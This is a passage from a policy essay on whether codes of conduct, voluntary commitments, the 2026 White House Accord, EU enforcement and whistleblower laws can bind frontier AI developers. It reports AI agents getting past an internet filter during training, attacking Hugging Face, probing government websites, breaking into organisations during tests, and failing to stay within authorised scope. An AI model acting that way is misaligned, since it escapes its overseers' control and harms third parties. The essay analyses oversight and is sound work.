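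Most of the research in the meta-analysis can't prove that enforcement was the cause. A company that punishes misconduct may also have more honest managers or hire more careful people. Employees who behave well may have a higher opinion of their employer. Many of the studies, like the ACM experiment, asked people about imaginary situations.

Research on university honour codes has similar strengths and weaknesses. Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño surveyed about 6,000 students at 31 American colleges and universities in the early 1990s. Students at institutions with honour codes reported less cheating, but cheating was even more closely related to how much students thought their classmates cheated. Under a traditional honour code, students may sign a pledge, sit examinations without supervision and judge one another's cases. These practices show each student that others take the code seriously,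 which Luegenbiehl and Davis think a profession's code should also do. However, honest students may prefer colleges with honour codes, so the codes may not explain all of the difference in cheating.

In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported that people cheated less on a test if they had first tried to recall the Ten Commandments. This suggested that a reminder of moral standards could reduce cheating without any punishment. In 2018, a group of laboratories repeated the experiment with more than 4,000 participants and did not find this effect.

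Another well-known study, from 2012, claimed that people were more honest on a form if they signed it before filling it in rather than after. A team that included the original researchers failed to reproduce the effect in 2020. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021, after other researchers found evidence that somebody had fabricated the data in its experiment on car-insurance customers.

These failures weaken the case for relying on oaths and reminders to make AI researchers more careful. A promise might still help if colleagues know about it and can object when someone breaks it. The experiments didn't test this, because the participants were alone and nobody was going to hold them to what they had read or signed.

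### What a questionnaire cannot measure

The ACM experiment tested whether a code changes a person's private judgment. But a developer who already knows what is right may need a code for other purposes, such as giving her a reason to refuse that her manager will accept. In a questionnaire, refusing has no consequences and nobody argues with the answer. Lund gave the safe answer when his engineers first advised him, then abandoned it when Mason pressed him. An experiment that recorded only his first answer would have missed his reversal, which mattered more.

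A code could also influence the employer. A manager who expects every engineer to refuse may never ask for cheating software, so the dilemma would not arise. A study that presents the dilemma to everyone would not measure this effect or any ethics washing by the employer.

Small effects can also matter a great deal when one person is enough to expose a scheme. Suppose ten engineers know about cheating software and each has a 1% chance of reporting it to the authorities. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If a code raised each engineer's chance to 6%, the chance of at least one report would rise to about 46%. Detecting a rise from 1% to 6% would take an experiment with more than 200 people in each group, about four times as many as the ACM experiment had among professionals. The calculation also assumes that the engineers decide independently, but at Volkswagen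 they may have taken one another's silence as a reason to keep quiet.

Famous cases overrepresent refusals that failed, which is the opposite bias from a questionnaire that finds no effect of refusing because it never tests refusal. People know about Boisjoly because the shuttle was lost. If Lund had kept to his first answer, NASA would have postponed the launch and few people outside Thiokol would have heard of the argument. Luegenbiehl and Davis attribute NASA's good safety record before Challenger to its practice of not launching without the engineers' approval, so there may have been many successful refusals.

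Better evidence would come from records of ordinary disputes at work. Researchers could count how often engineers cite a code when they object and how often their managers give way, then compare each company's counts before and after a professional body starts to punish breaches. AI companies could keep records of objections to training runs and releases, but outsiders would need access to them, because a company has little reason to publish the objections it overruled.

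## Have AI companies kept their own safety commitments?

No professional body can bar a frontier AI developer from practising, so the nearest thing to a working code of conduct is the companies' own voluntary commitments. These are public promises that no law requires them to make or keep. The first important ones date from 2023, so there is now a record of what the companies have done to compare them with.

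### Scoring the promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to let insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, to report publicly on what the models could do, and to protect the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. None of the commitments required a company to stop doing anything.

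Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 companies. A company earned a point only if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

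A company could score zero in this study without having broken its promise, because only one of the eight commitments was to publish information, and companies have good reasons not to reveal their defences to thieves. A point is also weak evidence that a company kept its promise, since some of the criteria are easy to meet (one is whether the company advances AI safety research) and the evidence comes from the companies themselves. The scores also can't show whether a company would have done the same without signing. They do show how little the public could verify about the commitments, which is why Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each one within a fixed time, such as six months.

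The promises also depended on political support. In November 2024, with Donald Trump about to return to office, FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reported that only some of the 16 companies would say they were sticking to them. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

The commitments that 16 companies made around the Seoul summit in May 2024 went further, because they included a condition for stopping. The signatories included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. According to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*, they agreed to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. But if each company decides what counts as sufficient, it can keep the promise by setting a low standard.

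The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026, as reported by the campaign website *Do not accept*, suggests that this part of the promises has weakened. Four companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause. No company scored above a C+ overall. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta a D+, and xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek an F. The best grade for preventing catastrophe was a C−. The institute wants a prohibition on superintelligence, so it probably grades more strictly than the companies would like, but anyone can check whether a company has rewritten a published promise.

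### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known of these promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which defined a series of safety levels, each with precautions for models of a certain capability. If its ability to build more capable models outran its ability to take those precautions, Anthropic wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The sentence set no condition about what rivals were doing.

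Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that pledge. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), summarising a report in TIME, says that a delay now requires Anthropic to consider itself the leader in the AI race and to believe that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still had an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

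The company gave two main reasons, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026) by the research organisation GovAI. One was the collective action problem, because less responsible companies could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

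The other reason was that the old policy discouraged honesty. Announcing that a model had reached a dangerous level would have triggered very expensive precautions or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to announce it. Any rule has this defect if it lets a company decide when the rule applies to it. Making the consequences milder is one remedy, but having somebody else decide would also have worked and would have kept the pause.

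Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had even warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company had bound itself irrevocably. On this account, Anthropic broke no promise, but the promise was less firm than it sounded. Anthropic could revise its policy in response to competitors, which a licensed engineer cannot do with a building code.

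Many outsiders took it as a breach. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some concluded that AI companies' safety commitments were worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read an early draft and told TIME that Anthropic "believes it needs to shift into triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. If he is right, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when the circumstances it was meant for arose.

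The new condition could also end a pause before the safeguards are ready. If Anthropic is three months ahead and pauses while its rivals continue, after three months it will lose its lead and, with it, its reason to keep pausing. If every company adopted the same rule, those in second and third place would never have to stop.

The revised policy is stricter about disclosure. Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months, and since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, can request outside reviews of those reports, according to Anthropic (2026). The public may learn more about the dangers than it did under the old policy, but the company now has less of an obligation to stop development.

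### Pauses after incidents

Even without firm pledges, both leading companies stopped some of their work in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong.

On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered training that prepared the latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026).

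The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had also given up its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

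Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. The pause came a month after it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

| Measure | Trigger | Length | What the company gave up | Could an outsider check it? |
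|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | Training time before a major release | Not without access to the company |
| OpenAI, September | An agent's escape, or the probing of government sites | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | Most work on its best models | Not without access to the company |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | No new date | A product it had planned to sell in October | The missing release, but not the test results |
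| Anthropic, August | Followed break-ins during tests | Several weeks | Some training and evaluation | Not without access to the company |

The pauses were meaningful because a developer in a close race loses something by idling its best models for even two weeks, and shelving a finished product costs revenue. The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is the most encouraging of the four because OpenAI acted on a test result before the public had used the model.

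But the pauses were short, and the company that had caused the problem decided when it was fixed. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest run, and its August repairs did not prevent another escape 17 days later. California sued the company in November. The state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim, but if the count is right, only a small share of the incidents led to announced pauses.

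This kind of restraint also depends on somebody noticing a problem. According to its incident report, OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. That was a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, with these incidents in the news, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four steps, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes:

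1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees all of this and receives the reports.

Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that the agreement, which Trump called "morally binding", is not legally binding. It sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance and does not specify who the auditors are or what they must test. The four steps send the auditors' findings to the company's own board and do not require the company to publish them. They also set no condition under which a company must stop training, so the Accord requires less of companies than the Seoul commitments did two years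 earlier.

It does have deadlines, which the 2023 commitments lacked. After officials met the companies on 3 December, CNA (2026) reported the following dates:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance.

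The deadline for naming auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards they could audit against. But outsiders will be able to check whether a company has named an auditor by New Year, which was not possible for most of the promises made in 2023.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator embedded in a company could check many things that outsiders cannot, such as whether a pause happened. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit evaluators and give them access like an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

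Anthropic came closer to its promise. On 15 October it announced that six METR researchers had received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customers' data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, though it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. No other organisation has this much freedom. Others, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

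OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table follows the terms that Mowshowitz sets out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; restrictions on using what staff say |
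| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

This is useful work, but it isn't what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. An employee who wants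 to report that a manager skipped a test would be unlikely to use such a channel.

Apollo may publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, which gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate. But Mowshowitz points out that none of the four projects examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the question that matters most for a code.

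OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI had fired him and two other safety researchers over how they shared information with outsiders, so he has a grievance, but the published terms support his description. OpenAI presented the programme as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, which asks only for independent assessment and is easier to satisfy than Altman's pledge.

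Even when outside evaluators get deep access, the public does not necessarily see the evidence. In a separate project, METR studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October to find out how quickly its models were improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as writing that "we redacted a lot" because the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster. The second reason is serious, but readers then have to trust METR's judgment more than METR itself considers ideal.

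### Slowing down before anything goes wrong

Anthropic's delay of its next model is the clearest case of a frontier developer holding back without an incident prompting it. On 30 November Dario Amodei said that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, would start in January instead of November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment work, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

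Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay happened. Nobody else saw the original date or will see the training start. The best evidence is that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. METR's embedded team might also be able to confirm the date, unless Anthropic treated it as confidential.

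The delay did not visibly hurt Anthropic with investors. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day. Tech Trenches points out that the delay also did not hold up the products Anthropic was selling, since new versions of its Fable and Mythos models had come out on 9 November. An earlier decision to hold back Mythos from February to June may have set the company back more. Amodei himself estimated in October that Anthropic had probably given up much of a lead of several months by doing so.

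METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Even if the six-week delay stopped all progress, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace, or about 60 weeks at the bottom of METR's range, and the delay affects only one stage of training. METR's measure relies on tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the speed-up, but a six-week delay would not cancel even a modest one.

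METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, though it considers that figure very uncertain too. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of this kind. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed it. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy. Under the old policy, a company in this situation had an incentive to stay silent, so this will test whether the new policy works better.

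Amodei argues that competition can also spread good practice. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety measure and tell the companies they turned down, those companies become more interested in it. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators fits this account, but OpenAI then delivered a weaker version. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which pushes others to race too, although it could still set an example on safety from second place.

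So far no developer is known to have held back for longer than its lead over its rivals. The companies have made real sacrifices, but only ones that a leading company can bear. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Unlike the current policy, that promise doesn't mention competitors, but it includes no criterion for deciding that safe AI is impossible, and Mowshowitz asks why Amodei is confident that he would find out in time. A more modest test will come in January 2027 if the safeguards are still not ready and a rival has caught up.

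## What would make a code for AI researchers binding?

Only some codes and promises have restrained people. The table applies the five questions for judging a code to 12 examples and shows whether people complied with each.

| Case | Whom did it bind? | What did it forbid or require? | How would anyone notice a breach? | What would follow? | What did obeying cost? | Did people comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
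| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Biologists, informally | No high-risk experiments | Published papers | Disapproval | Seven months | Yes |
| Bird flu pause, 2012 | Scientists who joined | No studies of spread between mammals | Published papers | Disapproval | A year | Yes |
| Heritable gene editing, 2015 | Nobody formally | No pregnancies with edited embryos | Ethics review, using the scientist's own papers | Nothing under the norm itself | Very little | No, one scientist broke it |
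| Mirror life, 2024 | Mainly publicly funded scientists | No mirror organisms | Funders' checks | Loss of funding | Very little | Yes, so far |
| Fission papers, 1940 | Physicists in America | No sensitive publications | Editors saw each paper | The journal held it back | Delayed credit | Mostly |
| Nuremberg Code, 1947 | Later researchers, informally | Consent | Nobody checked | Nothing | Some studies | Often not |
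| Trial registration, 2005 | Authors in leading medical journals | Registration in advance | Editors checked | No publication | Some paperwork | Yes |
| Missouri engineering licence | Licensed engineers | No gross negligence | Investigation | Loss of licence | Time for checks | Not at the Hyatt |
| ACM code, 2018 | ACM members | Avoiding harm | Complaints | Expulsion at most | Varies | No effect in one experiment |
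| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies | Tests, reports and security | What companies published | Nothing | Staff and testing | Public evidence for 53% on average |
| Anthropic's pledge, 2023 | Anthropic | A pause if safeguards fell behind | Anthropic's own tests | Nothing | Possibly its lead | Anthropic replaced it in 2026 |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Six companies | Controls and audits | Missed deadlines | Nothing | Staff and fees | Too early to tell |

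In the cases where people complied, the rule applied to a specific act, others could detect a breach, and obeying required little sacrifice or was temporary. The rule on gene editing met the first and last conditions, but the only check relied on documents that He Jiankui could forge. Formal penalties mattered less than one might expect, since the biologists of 1974 paused their experiments without any. These well-known cases are not a representative sample, so the pattern is only suggestive.

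Frontier AI differs from other fields most in how much a company gives up by following a code. A binding code therefore has to make breaches more likely to be detected, increase the penalty, or make rivals wait too so that a company gains less from a breach.

### A licence for whoever approves the training

The first obstacle is that anyone with a computer can do some AI research without a licence. The field is also so diverse that, as the University of Oxford guide notes, much of it may have no professional body to apply sanctions. Licensing every AI researcher would mostly burden people whose work endangers nobody.

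Few people can order a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A government could license only them, just as only the engineer who authorises a bridge's plans needs a licence. Before training began, the licence holder would certify that the company had finished a named set of safety tests. A board could take away her licence if she signed a false certificate. She could also refuse to sign more easily than an ordinary employee, because her manager could not ask an unlicensed colleague to sign instead.

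Frontier AI has no such licensing system. An examination could not test whether candidates knew how to align a superintelligence, so a licence could guarantee only that its holder had followed a procedure. A company might also look for a licence holder who would sign any certificate it gave her. The board would need inspectors with access to the test results, since otherwise it would learn that a certificate was false only if an employee reported it or an accident revealed it.

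### Funders, conferences and suppliers of computing power

Conferences could copy the medical journals and refuse papers about large models unless the developers had registered the training run and its safety tests in advance. This would be easy to enforce, and ICML has already rejected papers over a broken rule. But frontier developers could avoid the rule by not submitting papers, just as they can do without public grants. Investors have far more influence over these companies and could require safety tests as a condition of funding, but they stand to gain from a faster release.

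Suppliers of computing power are more promising gatekeepers, because nobody can train a frontier model without chips. A cloud company or chip maker could refuse a very large order until the customer showed a licence or an auditor's certificate. Existing laws use computing power mainly to decide who has duties. The EU presumes that a model poses large-scale risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law starts at 10²⁶. Neither law stops a company from using more computing power than that.

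Suppliers are unlikely to do this voluntarily. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon has a stake in Anthropic worth billions, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Google designs its own chips and trains its own models on them. A law would have to make Microsoft and Amazon refuse customers they partly own, and make Google deny chips to its own projects. Better training methods would also gradually make any fixed threshold less useful.

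### The European code

The European Union has done the most to back a code with law. Independent experts drafted its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which appeared on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, imposes the underlying duties on every company that offers such models in Europe. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused to sign when the code came out, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

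A company that refuses to sign still has to comply with the law in another way, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. Signatories must assess the risk of large-scale harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. They must also protect the model from theft, report serious incidents and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. They must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and may continue to develop, release or use a model only if the risk stays within that limit. The White House Accord has no such condition. But each company sets its own limit, which was also the weakness of the Seoul commitments.

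Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

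Suppose a company with a turnover of €50 billion would gain €2 billion by releasing a model before finishing its tests. The largest possible fine is €1.5 billion. If the AI Office has an even chance of finding out, the expected fine is €750 million, so the company profits from breaking the rule. If Europe provides a fifth of its turnover, being shut out for a year would cost it €10 billion in sales. With the same even chance of being caught, the expected loss is €5 billion in sales, which exceeds the gain. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam also expects an order to stop using a system to hurt more than a fine, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

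So far the AI Office has mainly asked questions. In late August it sent its first formal requests to developers of the most advanced models, asking about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models in use. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which summarises a Euronews report.

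On 6 November, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). By early December, it had announced no fine under its AI Act powers.

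Whether the AI Act covers models before they go on sale could matter more than the size of the fines. The Act exempts some research and testing before sale, and lawyers told reporters that it therefore doesn't cover the summer's incidents. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran an internal research model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If the lawyers are right, a company could train a dangerous model and use it to design the next one without breaking the Act, as long as it sold neither. The ACM's clause on deployment has a similar gap.

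The most demanding duties also depend on what companies declare about themselves. In an open letter described by Uuk, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked the EU to build its own capacity to check those claims, such as those about computing power and test results. Without that capacity, the AI Office could have little chance of detecting breaches, despite its strong powers.

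### Whistleblowers and state laws

Employees are often the first to know that a company has skipped a test. The EU's AI Office now has an inbox where staff and contractors can report a developer in any EU language and answer follow-up questions while staying anonymous. The office would be an obvious example of the "appropriate authorities" that the AAAI code mentions but does not name.

Anonymity offers less protection in a small team. If only five people knew about the skipped test, their manager could probably guess who had reported it. A whistleblower therefore also needs a law against retaliation where she works, which for most staff at the leading Western companies is the United States.

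California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act to the authorities. It also requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. The Act's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

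The Act also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company promises to finish certain tests before training a new model, starting the training early becomes a violation that an employee can report. A company can still rewrite its framework if it publishes its reasons, as Anthropic did with its policy. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a frontier developer, so the law probably depends more on publicity than on fines.

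### Who pays the auditors?

California requires the largest developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not make them hire any. The EU expects outside evaluation of the most capable models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both let evaluators in. When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, he compared them to the supervisors the American government stations inside large banks. Those supervisors work for the government, whereas evaluators at AI companies need the companies' permission to be there.

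Critics already question evaluators' independence. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop pretending that METR is independent, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, says some of METR's funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The article adds that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as another evaluator.

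Neither fact shows that an evaluator has been lenient. But a firm that earns $200 million a year from one client has a strong reason to keep that client happy, so the Accenture contract is a greater concern than METR's indirect ties. If a regulator chose and paid the auditors, most of this incentive would disappear, but there would still be too few people who understand frontier models and have never worked for or taken money from anyone with a stake in them.

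### An incident register

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee AI systems capable of cyberattacks. The body would set standards for containing these systems and keep a register of significant security incidents, which would eventually become public. The signatories argue that voluntary commitments are not enough, and want developers to isolate such systems from outside networks at first and submit to independent oversight, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

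Parts of such a register already exist. The European code gives companies two to 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm. California generally allows 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will allow 72 hours. Separate national reports make it hard to see whether the same fault has appeared at several companies, and an international register would solve that problem.

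Incident reporting would still miss incidents that nobody noticed. Virkkunen said companies sometimes seem unaware of what their own agents are doing, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Reports from victims could help estimate how many incidents companies miss. Suppose companies report 40 incidents, victims report 30, and 20 are on both lists. The companies have then reported two-thirds of the incidents that victims reported. If they reported the same share of all incidents, there were about 60. The two lists together contain 50, so about ten are missing from both. The true number would be higher if some incidents were hard for anyone to notice.

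A register could supply the evidence for stopping a company from training a model, but it would not stop the company on its own. The proposed body could compel reports only if governments gave it that power.

### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

An agreement among companies would reduce what each gains by racing, but it might be illegal. On 18 September 2026, four AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. They say the companies agreed to slow down when their leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, and that subscribers will get less for their money. The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports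 that they accept that safety requires slower development but want each company to answer for itself.

The claim is unproven, and public agreement with an essay may not amount to a deal. An actual deal would be legally riskier. American courts weigh the benefits of many agreements between competitors against the harm, but they treat a bare agreement to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a pacing agreement the same way.

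The National Society of Professional Engineers' code barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous work, but the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. A code for AI researchers could face the same objection if it limited competition between their employers, however good its reasons.

Several current and former officials doubt that AI companies need an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said combining regulation with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Companies can also ask the department to review a plan in advance. A 2014 policy statement already reassures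 companies sharing technical information about cyberattacks, but it does not cover agreements about the pace of development or release dates. A favorable letter from the government also would not prevent customers from suing.

Sacks's simpler answer is that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field and can slow down without anyone's permission. Altman also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They are right about steps a company can take alone, such as admitting evaluators. But permission to act alone is not enough if each company will slow down only when it trusts the others to do the same.

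A law that set the pace for every frontier developer would avoid most of the difficulty, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement among themselves. American law generally lets competitors lobby together for such a rule. Congress would still have to pass it, and the companies' critics could object to terms that favoured the leaders.

### Developers in other countries

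A national code can reach foreign companies that want to sell in that country. The AI Office's August requests went to Chinese companies as well as American ones, according to Arab48. The EU has some influence over any developer that needs European customers, little over a company that leaves the European market, and almost none over a government laboratory that builds AI for its own use.

Those cases would need an international agreement that China helps write. Tom's Hardware reported that China Daily compared Amodei's proposal to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list. Researchers have found it easier to work together. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), on priorities for safety research, lists participants from China's Fudan University, Zhejiang University and Huawei. Like the Tianjin guidelines in biology, it shows that experts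 from rival countries can discuss the same risks, but it does not bind their employers.

Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. The EU renewed its own push for global rules after Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November, Uuk reports. The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests an international agreement needs permanent inspectors as well as a text. Until such an agreement exists, a strict national code will cost domestic companies more than their foreign rivals, and the domestic companies will keep citing this as a reason to weaken the code.

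### Who answers for research that AI does?

Anthropic reports that its AI model led 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026. A code that relies on a researcher's conscience has less effect on that share of the work. If an engineer refused to start a training run before the tests were complete, her manager could give the job to an AI agent. Nobody can penalize the agent, so a person has to answer for what it does.

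In the Hyatt Regency case, Jack Gillum's seal on the drawings made him responsible for another engineer's mistakes. A code could similarly require a named person to approve each project that an AI system leads and to accept responsibility for the result, even if she didn't know every step.

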